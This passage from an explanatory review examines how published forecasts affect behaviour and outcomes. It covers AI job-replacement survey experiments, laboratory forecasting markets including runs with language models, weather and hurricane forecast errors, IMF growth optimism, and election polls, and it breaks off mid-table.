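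So the experiment is good evidence that reading one of these dates once had little influence on policy preferences. It is much weaker evidence about what people would want if they expected AI to replace most workers within two years, because hardly any participants seem to have come to expect that.

Its size also limits what it can detect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a rise in support for a policy from 50% to 58%, but would usually miss a rise to 53%, which could still matter in a close vote.

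### Estimates of what AI could do

Many widely quoted numbers about AI and jobs are estimates of how much of a job a machine could technically do, and they aren't tied to a date. An employer who reads one still has to guess whether and when anyone will buy the machine.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested estimates of this kind on German tax advisers, most of whom they could reach through the profession's compulsory register. In a survey that ran from November 2024 to April 2025, advisers were asked what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Some randomly chosen advisers then saw their own answers beside figures from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, while a control group saw only their own answers.

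The institute's score for a job is the percentage of its core tasks that current technology could fully automate. The scores were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Brüll and colleagues stress that these scores should not be read as predictions of job loss.

The advisers had underestimated the scores, and they raised their estimates after seeing the real ones, especially for clerks and assistants. They also expected higher revenue and profits, with very little of the gain going to wages. More of them planned to train their staff, and they became more open to adopting AI, but their plans to hire and dismiss people did not change. The researchers also linked the survey to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies that the advisers' firms posted.

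The vacancy records make this one of the more convincing results on AI, because they show what firms did as well as what they said. Even so, the scores gave employers little reason to cut jobs. Tax clerks scored 100% largely because ordinary accounting software could handle bookkeeping, payroll and similar tasks even before generative AI, yet firms still employed them. Germany had also been short of such staff for years. A national schedule largely fixes what advisers may charge, so a firm was most likely to profit from automation by having each clerk serve more clients.

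The lack of change in vacancies is therefore weak evidence of how the same employers would respond to a credible forecast that they would need half as many clerks by a certain year. The result also covers only a short period, and a small firm may go a long time without advertising a job.

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether estimates like these affect people's views of the whole economy. In May and June 2024, the researchers surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan and collected 4,144 responses. They told one group that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs "in the future" and another that it could replace 47%. The text gave no dates, so participants had to supply their own.

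In Japan, people who came to expect more job replacement also expected higher inflation, which the researchers attribute to an expected rise in investment. They also became more willing to use generative AI at work. Americans changed their beliefs about job replacement too, but on average their inflation expectations did not change significantly and they became no more willing to use AI. They did expect weaker demand for labour in the short term, especially the well educated.

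The contrast between the countries is hard to interpret. Aoki and colleagues asked about many outcomes over several periods and compared several groups of workers, so a few differences would probably look significant by chance. The treatment also made a stronger claim than the studies behind it. Those studies estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, but the researchers changed "exposed" to "replaced" to make the statement clearer, and did not name the sources. One of the studies dated from 2017, before today's generative AI.

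### Videos for managers

Managers matter more than most readers of these forecasts because they can slow the adoption of AI or stop hiring. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three roughly two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another covered the exposure of jobs to AI and early evidence of its effects on employment, and the control video gave facts about AI companies. None of the videos mainly forecast a date, although the employment video combined estimates of what AI could do with evidence of what it had already done.

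The employment video reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video also reduced managers' staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

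If managers acted on these intentions, the employment video would be partly self-defeating, because fewer firms would adopt AI and so AI would replace fewer workers. It would also be partly self-fulfilling, because firms would employ fewer people, as the video might lead viewers to expect. A researcher who tracked only employment would conclude that the prediction had come true and might wrongly attribute the lower employment to AI.

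It is not clear that managers would act on these intentions, which Merritt and colleagues measured on five-point scales in the same survey, shortly after the video. Some managers may also have guessed what the researchers expected to find. The response to the productivity video is some evidence against this, since managers who wanted to please the researchers should have become keener on AI after watching it. But more than 70% already felt positive about AI before the experiment, so their views had less room to improve than to worsen.

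The results also differ from those in Germany, where employers who learned that AI could do more of their staff's work became more open to adopting it and did not change their hiring plans. The German employers saw a set of scores, while the managers watched a narrated video about displaced workers. The different results may be due to the tone of the material, the occupations, or the year between the two surveys.

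### Political statements and short readings

Experiments can also show how talk about AI affects people when the text they read is less like a forecast. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy fictitious political statements that combined predictions about AI with policy promises. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic and balanced ones each made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did, which is a good reason to discount stated intentions in the other AI experiments.

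Experts are harder to recruit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four short texts and asked them to rate nine statements before and after. One text was a near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a news article that did not mention existential risk. With about 28 experts per text, the study could easily detect only large differences between the texts. More than three quarters of the experts agreed before reading that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the texts had limited room to increase agreement on that point.

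A newer design separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of merely bringing AI to mind. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* in June 2026. They plan to show 1,500 people videos about technology as a substitute for human labour or a complement to it, with an unrelated economics video as the control. A separate random draw will decide whether the later questions begin by asking participants to think about advances in AI. The researchers also plan to record whether people opt in to training, which is closer to behaviour than asking about their intentions.

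### When everyone reads the forecast

These experiments measure what happens when a few people read a forecast and almost everyone else carries on as usual. A published forecast may reach most of the people in a market at once, and they then respond to one another as well as to the forecast. Multiplying the average response by the number of readers can therefore overestimate or underestimate the total effect, or even give an impossible result.

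In the experiment with American workers, a few hundred people could buy shares after reading an optimistic forecast without affecting the price. But if every investor read the same forecast and wanted to buy, they would need someone to sell to them, and the price would rise until enough people changed their minds. The experiment would greatly overstate how many extra shares investors ended up holding, and it would miss the rise in price.

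The effect on spending might instead grow if many more people saw the forecast. Workers who expected a recession planned to spend less, and a thousand people spending a little less would not harm the economy. If millions did so, shops would sell less and might lay off staff, who would then cut their own spending. The forecast could therefore help cause a recession even if it had only a small effect on each reader.

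Researchers can capture some of these reactions by randomising larger groups, as they have done with monsoon forecasts for farmers, or by building small laboratory markets where participants' expectations determine the price. But even a large group of ordinary readers may be the wrong group to study, because an AI forecast might affect the outcome mainly through a handful of ministers or company directors. A survey of 2,440 adults cannot show how one of them would respond. To find out, researchers would need to do something like randomly choose which officials to brief.

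## Forecasts in laboratory markets

Economists can study how forecasts affect prices by building a market in a laboratory. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict a price, and the experimenter pays them for accuracy. A computer applies the experimenter's rule to the average prediction to set the price, and then everyone predicts again. Because the experimenter knows the rule, she can calculate how much any forecast changes the price, while researchers studying markets outside the laboratory have to estimate it.

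### Two markets with opposite feedback

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two kinds of market. In one, participants advised the producers of a good that cannot be stored, such as a crop. Producers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price, so the feedback is negative:

price = (20/21)(123 − average forecast) + noise

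In the other, participants advised investors, who buy more of an asset when they expect its price to be high. Their buying raises the price, so the feedback is positive:

price = (20/21)(average forecast + 3) + noise

The noise rarely moved the price by more than 1. In both markets, an average forecast of 60 produces a price of 60, which economists call the equilibrium or fundamental price.

Suppose every participant forecasts 50. The crop price will be (20/21) × 73, or about 69.5, and the asset price will be (20/21) × 53, or about 50.5. Participants could score up to 1,300 points per period, and scored nothing if they missed by more than 7. Those in the crop market miss by 19.5 and score nothing, so they have a strong reason to change their forecasts. Those in the asset market miss by only 0.5 and score 1,294 points, although the price is almost 10 below its equilibrium.

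Without the noise, both rules have the form price = 60 + b(average forecast − 60), where b is the strength of the feedback. The table adds two invented markets for comparison.

| Feedback (b) | Price if the average forecast is 50 | Forecast error | Change in price compared with a forecast of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 (crop market) | 69.5 | 19.5 | +9.5 |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5 | −5 |
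| 0.95 (asset market) | 50.5 | 0.5 | −9.5 |

When b is 0, no forecast can affect the price. The forecast influences the price equally in the crop and asset markets, but it is badly wrong in one and almost perfect in the other.

One market settles faster because of how people respond to their errors, not just because of the rules. If everyone forecast the last price, the gap from 60 would shrink by about 5% per period in both markets, although the crop price would alternate between above and below 60. Participants who forecast 50 and then saw a crop price of 69.5 might next forecast the midpoint, 59.8, which would produce a price of 60.2. In the asset market, forecasting the midpoint after the same initial forecast would produce a price of 50.7.

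The experiment took place in Amsterdam in February 2003, with 78 participants, most of them students. They formed six crop markets and seven asset markets, with six people in each, and forecast the price for 50 periods. They knew roughly what kind of market they were in, but not the price rule or one another's forecasts. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) report in a working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, that most of the crop prices swung widely at first, then settled close to 60 well before the tenth period. Asset prices mostly moved in slow waves around 60, and in two markets they tended to stay above it.

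Participants in the asset markets nevertheless learned to predict the price sooner. Most were within 5% of it by period 4, compared with period 8 in the crop markets. Nearly everyone in both types of market earned close to the maximum. The asset forecasters predicted the price accurately while their shared errors kept it away from 60.

Human participants in the asset markets also followed trends. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, report an average trend coefficient of 0.67 for them and zero for those in the crop markets. With a coefficient of 0.67, a participant who sees the price rise from 50 to 52 adds about 1.3 to her next forecast. If the others do the same, the price keeps rising, which seems to confirm the trend.

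One person's mistake could have a lasting effect in the asset markets. If one of six participants forecasts a price 60 too high, the average forecast rises by 10 and the asset price by 9.5. The others see the higher price and may take it as the start of a trend. In the crop markets, prices soon returned to 60 after such mistakes.

### How forecasts can sustain a bubble

An asset price can move much further from its fundamental value if participants have to forecast one period further ahead. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, used this rule:

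today's price = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3)/1.05

The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate on cash was 5%. Participants knew both numbers, so they could have worked out the fundamental price, 3/0.05 = 60. Yet Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Spirits* that five of the six markets produced a bubble, which they define as a price above 300 for at least three periods. The peak price averaged about 790 across the six markets. Bubbles took about 16 periods to form, but after the peak the price halved in about three.

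Dividing by 1.05 is the same as multiplying by 20/21, so the strength of the feedback had not changed. The timing of the forecasts probably explains much of the difference. In the 2003 experiment, an average forecast of 200 would have produced a price of 193 in the same period. Participants would have missed by almost 7 and earned very little, so accurate forecasters could not have kept the price that high. Under the later rule, a forecast of 200 for the next period makes the current price 193. That forecast comes true if, in the next period, participants forecast 207 for the period after it. Forecasts can therefore stay accurate while the price climbs, as long as participants keep raising them.

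Economists call this a rational bubble if the part of the price above 60 grows at the interest rate, here 5% per period. Four of the five human bubbles grew significantly faster than that, which suggests participants were extrapolating the trend. Knowing the asset's true value did not necessarily help them, because their pay depended on predicting its price. In an experiment that Hommes and co-authors published in 2005, one participant forecast the fundamental price for four periods, then gave up and followed the trend.

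Feedback weakens when investors plan to hold an asset for longer, because the dividends matter more to them and the sale price matters less. At 5% interest, raising the expected sale price by 1 unit raises what a buyer would pay today by 0.95 if she plans to sell next period, but by only 0.38 if she plans to sell in 20 periods. Evans, Hommes and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*. Prices strayed from the fundamental value for long stretches when all participants had short horizons, but converged to it when even a modest share had long ones.

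### Publishing a projection to participants

In all these markets, participants' private forecasts set the price and nobody published a forecast. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020) added one in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*. They put 168 students at a Canadian university into 24 simulated economies of seven. Every period, the students forecast the next period's inflation and output gap, which is the difference between what an economy produces and its normal level. The median forecasts and random shocks to demand helped determine current inflation and output.

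The economies were divided into four sets of six. In one set, the simulated central bank published nothing. In each of the other three, it published a different kind of projection for the next five periods. All four sets faced the same sequences of shocks, so the projections were the only planned difference between them.

The students already had the equations that governed the economy and could see the current shock. A student who could do all the mathematics would have learned nothing from a projection based on those equations, though it could have saved the others a lot of work. The design therefore comes close to separating the effect of publishing a forecast from the effect of the information in it.

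The table gives the variability of inflation and the output gap in the second of two 30-period rounds, when students had some experience. A value of 1 is the variability that would occur if everyone used the equations to forecast rationally. The fourth column shows how many inflation forecasts in both rounds came within 0.05 percentage points of the bank's projection, or of the figure implied by its interest rate projection. For economies without a projection, it shows how many came that close to the rational forecast.

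| What the bank published | Inflation variability | Output gap variability | Matching inflation forecasts | Bank's average inflation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 | 1.06 | 11% | None |
| Interest rate | 1.14 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.33 points |
| Inflation and output gap, assuming rational forecasters | 1.04 | 0.97 | 38% | 0.24 points |
| Inflation and output gap, assuming backward-looking forecasters | 2.37 | 0.88 | 42% or 45% | 0.56 points |

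(The paper gives both 42% and 45% for the last group.)

Of the 38% of inflation forecasts that matched the rational projection, about 11 percentage points would probably have matched it anyway, judging by the comparison with unpublished forecasts. That leaves about 27 points as the effect of publication. Publishing this projection also made the output gap significantly less variable. The fall in the variability of inflation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

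These tests have only six observations for each kind of projection. The seven students in each economy influence one another through inflation and output, so together they count as one observation. A study of a real market would have the same problem, because thousands of traders may provide only one independent outcome.

The interest rate projection had no reliable effect on stability. To use it, students had to work out what it implied for inflation and output, and few seem to have done so. A forecast of one variable may therefore have little influence on another if readers have to work out the connection themselves.

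The backward-looking projection had the largest effect on inflation. The bank assumed that forecasters gave half the weight to the previous period's values, because people in an earlier experiment had forecast roughly this way. Many students copied the resulting projection. Others seem to have anticipated this and forecast even larger movements in inflation, which became more than twice as variable as in the rational case. The bank had not allowed for forecasters' reactions to its projection, and its own errors were also more than twice as large as with the rational projection.

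Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen say in their introduction that the rational projections made forecast errors significantly smaller, but they found no significant improvement when they compared the groups' median errors. The projections may have stabilised the economy mainly by bringing forecasts closer to the rational ones, while unpredictable shocks continued to cause errors.

Readers may also use a published projection because they expect others to use it. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* reports that participants relied on projections significantly less when they forecast alone and had no reason to think about other people's forecasts. Survey experiments that show a forecast to scattered individuals remove most of this motive, so they may underestimate how strongly people respond when everyone knows the others have read it too.

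### Language models as participants

Recent studies have replaced the human participants with large language models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reran the 2003 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like people, the models followed trends in the asset markets but not in the crop markets. Crop prices reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 periods with GPT-4 and in about 25 with GPT-3.5. But they never settled with GPT-4 if it could see only the most recent of its earlier answers. The models' forecasting rules varied less than people's.

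Saxena and colleagues repeated the 2008 bubble experiment with 15 newer models. When all six participants were copies of one model, five models produced bubbles at least some of the time, three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, but it stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning. Results varied so much between models that a researcher could get almost any result by choosing a suitable one.

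All three models that kept the price near 60 recognised either the original experiment or its main result when the researchers asked, so they may have been relying partly on what they had read in training. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, since no model knew how high the human bubbles had risen, and another model, o3, recognised the experiment but still produced bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title from an experiment in which participants trade as well as forecast.

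These studies are therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a forecast, but they are more useful for showing how much the mix of participants can matter. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, only two of which regularly produced bubbles on their own, and ran it 50 times. About half of the runs produced a bubble. In other markets, models that had kept to 60 among copies of themselves began following trends when the other five participants did. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the participants forecast as well as the price rule.

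### Applying the results to real markets

Forecasts probably had more influence in these experiments than they would in real markets, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to real markets. A computer turned every forecast directly into a price, whereas real investors may believe a forecast and not act on it. Six or seven people determined the whole outcome, and in the central bank experiment they saw the projection on their screens every period, with no competing news.

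The way participants form forecasts may be more realistic. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen cite Cornand and Hubert's finding that students in such experiments make large and persistent errors, much as households, firms and professional forecasters do. If that is right, the contrast between the crop and asset markets should carry over to real markets. Shared errors should last longer where acting on a forecast helps to make it true, especially where the feedback is strong.

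To use this result, a researcher needs to know the direction of the feedback, which can change over time. Heemeijer and colleagues suggest that the market for computer chips may behave like their crop market, because manufacturers who expect high prices expand production. But a forecast of high chip prices might also lead buyers to stock up immediately. The forecast could then raise prices for several months and lower them a few years later, when the new factories open. A study that covered only one of those periods would get the direction of the forecast's influence in the other wrong.

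## Weather forecast errors as natural experiments

Weather forecasts are easier to study than price forecasts because they cannot change the weather, so any influence they have must appear in downstream outcomes, such as deaths or storm damage. Researchers also have plenty of data, since meteorologists forecast the weather every day for thousands of places and then record what happened.

The usual method is a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others fixed:

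outcome = b(forecast) + c(actual weather) + controls

Here b is the influence of a forecast one unit higher, c is the effect of the weather itself, and the controls cover things like the place and the season. The forecast equals the actual weather plus the forecast error, so the equation can also take this form:

outcome = b(forecast error) + (b + c)(actual weather) + controls

With the actual weather held fixed, forecasts can differ only in their errors, so the errors alone determine the estimate of b. Suppose a county has two similar days that both reach 35°C. On the first, the forecast was 35°C and 20 people die. On the second, the forecast was 32°C and 23 people die. A forecast 3 degrees lower went with 3 more deaths, so b is −1 death per degree. If c is 3, a study that ignored forecasts would estimate that each degree of heat causes b + c = 2 deaths, because it would mix the harm from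 heat with the protection people get from expecting it.

This method assumes that forecast errors are unrelated to other causes of the outcome. That is more plausible for errors than for forecasts themselves, since a good forecaster has already used what she could know in advance. But something she could not foresee may cause both the error and the harm. Suppose nobody reads hurricane forecasts, and storms that strengthen just before landfall are harder to forecast. Suppose these storms also cause $3 billion of damage each, compared with $2 billion for other storms with the same wind speed. A researcher would attribute the extra $1 billion to forecast errors, even though nobody read the forecasts.

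Even unbiased forecasts tend to be too low on the hottest days (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026, *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*). Of the days with a forecast of 33°C, some reach 35°C and others only 31°C, so the hottest days are disproportionately those that exceeded their forecasts. Unless researchers control closely for the actual temperature, they will attribute some of the harm from heat to the forecast.

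### Temperature forecasts and deaths

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, combined records of all deaths in the continental United States with the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts. Their data cover April 2005 to July 2017 and contain 13.6 million observations, each for one county on one day. They controlled for actual temperature, rainfall, the date, and each county's seasonal patterns and trends. They also counted deaths over six days, so that a death hastened by a few days would not look like an extra one.

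The table shows how many more people died per 100,000 when a forecast error was 1°C larger. Temperatures are averages of the day's high and low. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Forecast temperature | Forecast too cold | Forecast too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 (−0.017 to 0.007) | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| 0–15°C | 0.007 (−0.001 to 0.015) | 0.004 (−0.004 to 0.012) |
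| 15–30°C | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) | 0.002 (−0.004 to 0.008) |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 (0.016 to 0.130) | 0.002 (−0.025 to 0.029) |

When the forecast for a very hot day is too cold, an extra degree of error adds about 3% to one day's deaths. About 2.2 people per 100,000 die on an average day, so in a city of a million people that is about 0.7 extra deaths.

Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not noticeably reduce them. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel out, so more accurate forecasts would save lives on average. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error of about 1°C would save 2,200 lives a year. They put the net value to the public at about a tenth of what those lives alone would be worth, partly because people bear costs when they act on forecasts.

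Adding controls for humidity, wind and air pollution barely changed the results for hot days. The main analysis also grouped days into 5-degree bands of actual temperature, and within a band, days with forecasts that were too cold tend to be hotter. With 1-degree bands, the effect of forecasts that were too cold shrank and the effect of those that were too hot grew, but the average stayed the same. The finding that forecast errors increase deaths therefore looks more secure than the finding that only forecasts that are too mild do so.

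Other records suggest how forecasts might affect deaths. On very hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast 1°C higher led people to spend about 40 fewer minutes on leisure and 28 more on housework and similar tasks. Household electricity use rose by 0.14%. A 40-minute change seems too large for a single degree, but the pattern would fit people staying at home and running the air conditioning.

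In a 2026 study, Shrader, Thies and colleagues used monthly death counts up to 2022 and also found that forecasts were especially deadly when they were too cool on hot days. They estimated that roughly halving forecast errors by 2100 would save about 2,000 lives a year even without further warming. This is close to the earlier figure, but it is not independent confirmation because the two studies share three researchers and much of their data.

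### Hurricane forecasts, protection and damage

In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each county, they reconstructed the official wind and rain forecasts from one to three days before landfall.

They first examined protective spending by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for measures such as evacuations and temporary flood barriers. Compared with counties where forecast winds were below 5 metres per second, counties with forecasts above 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) received about $36 million more, while those with forecasts of 20 to 25 metres per second received only $4 million more.

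This regression has no term for actual wind, so b could include some of the effect of the storm unless FEMA committed all the money before landfall. FEMA's records do not date the work, and its protective category includes search and rescue. Molina and Rudik acknowledge the problem and examine it in their robustness checks. Still, the spending figures are weaker evidence of influence than their results on damage, which hold actual wind and rain fixed.

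When the forecast wind speed was 4 to 6 metres per second too low, a county suffered $47 million more damage than one with a nearly accurate forecast. When it was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage was more than $220 million higher and federal recovery spending was over $20 million higher. Errors that large made up only about 1.7% of the observations.

Hurricane Katrina shows why these numbers might mislead. It strengthened more than expected just before landfall in 2005, so its forecasts were too low, and it was exceptionally destructive. Molina and Rudik therefore compared counties in the same state during the same hurricane. This rules out differences between storms as the cause of their result, but counties hit by the same storm could still differ in ways that produce it. For example, if the eye unexpectedly passes over one county, the sea may flood it more severely than a neighbour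 that had the same wind speed. The researchers had no data on storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm causes, although some of their checks allowed for wind direction and likely exposure to surge.

Forecasts that are too high can also waste money on protection. About 18% of the protective spending went to counties where winds stayed below 20 metres per second and caused little damage. Better forecasts should therefore reduce wasted protection as well as damage. Congress ordered a programme to improve hurricane forecasts in 2007, and Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements since then have cut total hurricane costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. This estimate is less direct than the damage results because it relies on a model in which people choose protection to minimise their expected costs. But the programme cost only about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, so the savings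 would exceed its cost even if the estimate were too high by a large factor.

### Monsoon forecasts and Indian farmers

Forecast errors are useful to researchers, but people have little reason to act on a forecast that is often wrong. The Indian Meteorological Department's monsoon rainfall forecast is an extreme case. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) cite a finding by the economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry that the forecast was uncorrelated with actual rainfall. Because such a forecast is almost random, any response to it would be a response to the forecast alone.

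Rosenzweig and Udry studied the same farmers over several years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between farmers, such as soil quality. In *Forecasting Profitability* (2013), they found that farmers adjusted their planting-time investments in response to the forecast in areas where it had some skill, but not where it had none. Other factors that varied from year to year, such as crop prices, are therefore less likely to explain the response, because they would have had to affect mainly the areas with skilful forecasts. In later work, they argued that accurate long-range forecasts could bring farmers very large gains.

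In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025), Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested an accurate monsoon forecast in the Indian state of Telangana. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany forecasts the monsoon's arrival there about 40 days in advance, and had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years. The researchers randomly divided 250 villages into one group offered the forecast, one offered insurance and one offered neither, and surveyed five farmers in each village.

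That year's forecast was for a monsoon of average timing. An early monsoon is better for crops, so this was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. Farmers' beliefs about when the monsoon would arrive were 26% closer to the actual date in forecast villages than in comparison villages. Those who had expected late rain increased their farm investment by 0.31 standard deviations and planted more land. Those who had expected early rain cut investment by 0.08 standard deviations, although that decrease could easily be due to chance. Farmers whose expectations were in between did not change their investment. Averaging all three groups would have hidden much of the forecast's influence.

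The evidence that farmers became better off is weaker. Food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040), and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). Farmers who had expected late rain produced more, but their farm profits did not increase. Floods hit many villages in early July, and the results for farmers who escaped them match the changes in investment much more closely. The forecast can't have affected who was flooded, so excluding flooded farmers is reasonable, but the remaining results describe a luckier season than most participants had.

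In 2025, the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, using AI weather models described in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). PxD, an organisation that helped send the forecasts, reports in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* that farmers received weekly text messages and that the models correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar had adjusted their planting decisions.

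These percentages do not measure the forecasts' influence. The report includes no comparison with farmers who received no messages, and many farmers might have delayed sowing anyway once they saw that the rain had stopped. Sending the first messages two weeks later to some randomly chosen districts would have provided a comparison, but farmers there would have gone without a useful forecast in the meantime. Comparing districts would also capture effects that a study of scattered villages misses, such as changes in local wages or seed prices when most farmers in an area plant at the same time.

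### Smog alerts and other thresholds

Many agencies issue a warning when a forecast reaches a fixed level, which allows researchers to use a regression discontinuity design. Matthew Neidell did this in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health* (2009), a study of smog alerts in Southern California. Officials there issued an alert when they forecast an ozone concentration of at least 0.20 parts per million. Days with forecasts of 0.19 and 0.20 should have similar weather and smog, but only those with a forecast of 0.20 have an alert. Neidell found that alerts significantly reduced attendance at major outdoor attractions.

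He also estimated how much ozone harms people with asthma. His estimates for children and older people were significantly larger when he accounted for the information people had received. If people stay indoors on smoggy days, hospital admissions understate how dangerous the smog would have been if they had gone out, which is the problem with estimating b + c.

As with Wisconsin's dropout labels, this comparison misses any effect the forecast has on both sides of the cutoff. The temperature studies suggest that forecasts can change outcomes without an alert. When Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine controlled for official warnings of excessive heat, their results for hot days did not change.

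Smog also differs from the weather because people help produce it. If an alert persuades enough people not to drive, it may reduce ozone below the level officials had forecast. A researcher who held actual ozone fixed would then miss any benefit from cleaner air.

### Growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund

This problem is more serious for economic forecasts, because actual growth is the outcome a researcher wants to explain and so can't be a control. Using the forecast error as the explanatory variable doesn't help, because the error is the forecast minus actual growth. An earthquake that reduces growth also makes the forecast look too optimistic, even if nobody read the forecast.

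In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022), Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems studied forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in difficulty. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for each country. They found that some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, so they used the allocation of chiefs to countries as an instrument for forecast optimism, to isolate differences in optimism that did not come from the countries themselves.

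Research has found that over-optimistic forecasts led to economic contractions a few years later. Governments, companies and households probably borrowed too much because they expected growth. On this evidence, the forecasts were self-defeating.

The result depends on the IMF not sending optimists to countries that were already heading for trouble. It might, for example, assign its most experienced staff to fragile economies, and those staff might also be more optimistic. Researchers can check for this by comparing countries' growth and debt before an optimist or a pessimist arrived. Measuring each chief's optimism from forecasts for other countries keeps bad luck in one country from making its chief look too optimistic. But a chief who worked mostly during a global recession would still seem optimistic everywhere, so researchers have to compare chiefs who were forecasting at the same time.

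The assumption that a chief affects growth only through the forecast is harder to defend. Mission chiefs also advise governments on their budgets and negotiate the terms of loans. An optimist may recommend more spending or accept a larger deficit, and the country could then borrow too much even if nobody outside the government saw the forecast. Similar growth before the chief arrived would not rule this out. A partial test would be to look separately at countries that were not borrowing from the IMF, where the chief had less power over policy. If optimism had the same effect there, the forecast would be a more likely cause. Without such a result, the study is better evidence about the effect of an optimistic mission chief than about the effect of publishing an optimistic number.

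## Election polls, exit polls and publication bans

Voters who read an election poll help decide the outcome it predicts. Some may stay at home because the race looks settled. Others may join the side that is ahead, which political scientists call bandwagon voting. A poll can also increase sympathy for the underdog, or lead supporters of a small party to vote tactically for a bigger one with a chance of winning.

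These responses can cancel out. Suppose candidates A, B and C would get 400, 350 and 100 votes in a district if nobody published a poll. A newspaper then publishes a poll that shows A ahead of B, with C far behind.

| Response to the poll | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters think the race is won and stay at home | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| B's supporters think it is lost and stay at home | 0 | −20 | 0 |
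| B's supporters switch to the likely winner | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Non-voters turn out for the underdog | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| C's supporters vote tactically for B | 0 | +30 | −30 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −30 |

A wins by 50 votes with or without the poll, even though the poll changed what 130 people did. A researcher who looked only at A's lead would find no effect. The drop in turnout from 850 to 820 voters would show part of the effect, but the secret ballot makes it hard to tell the separate responses apart.

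Economists usually explain the effect on turnout with a simple rule. A person votes if

pB + D > c

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she would gain if her side won, D is the value she puts on doing her duty, and c is the cost of voting. Suppose B is worth $10,000 to her, D is $4.50 and c is $5. If p is 1 in 10,000, then pB is $1 and she votes. If a poll convinces her that p is only 1 in a million, pB falls to one cent and she stays at home. Someone whose sense of duty is worth $6 votes either way, so polls should matter only to people who are nearly indifferent.

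### Voting after the result was known

In the 1980 US presidential election, the broadcaster NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner at 8:15 pm Eastern time, while people in western states were still voting. Researchers disagreed about whether this reduced turnout, partly because they could not observe the same states voting without the news. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses a better comparison from France's overseas territories.

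Until 2005, all of France voted on Sundays. At 8 pm in Paris, broadcasters announced an estimate of the result based on exit polls and early counts. It was only 2 pm in France's territories near the American continent and 9 am in French Polynesia, and many people there already knew who had won when they voted. In 2005, a reform moved voting in five western territories to Saturday. Four eastern territories had always voted before the mainland results came out, so they serve as the comparison group. The table shows average turnout in the presidential elections just before and just after the reform.

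| | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
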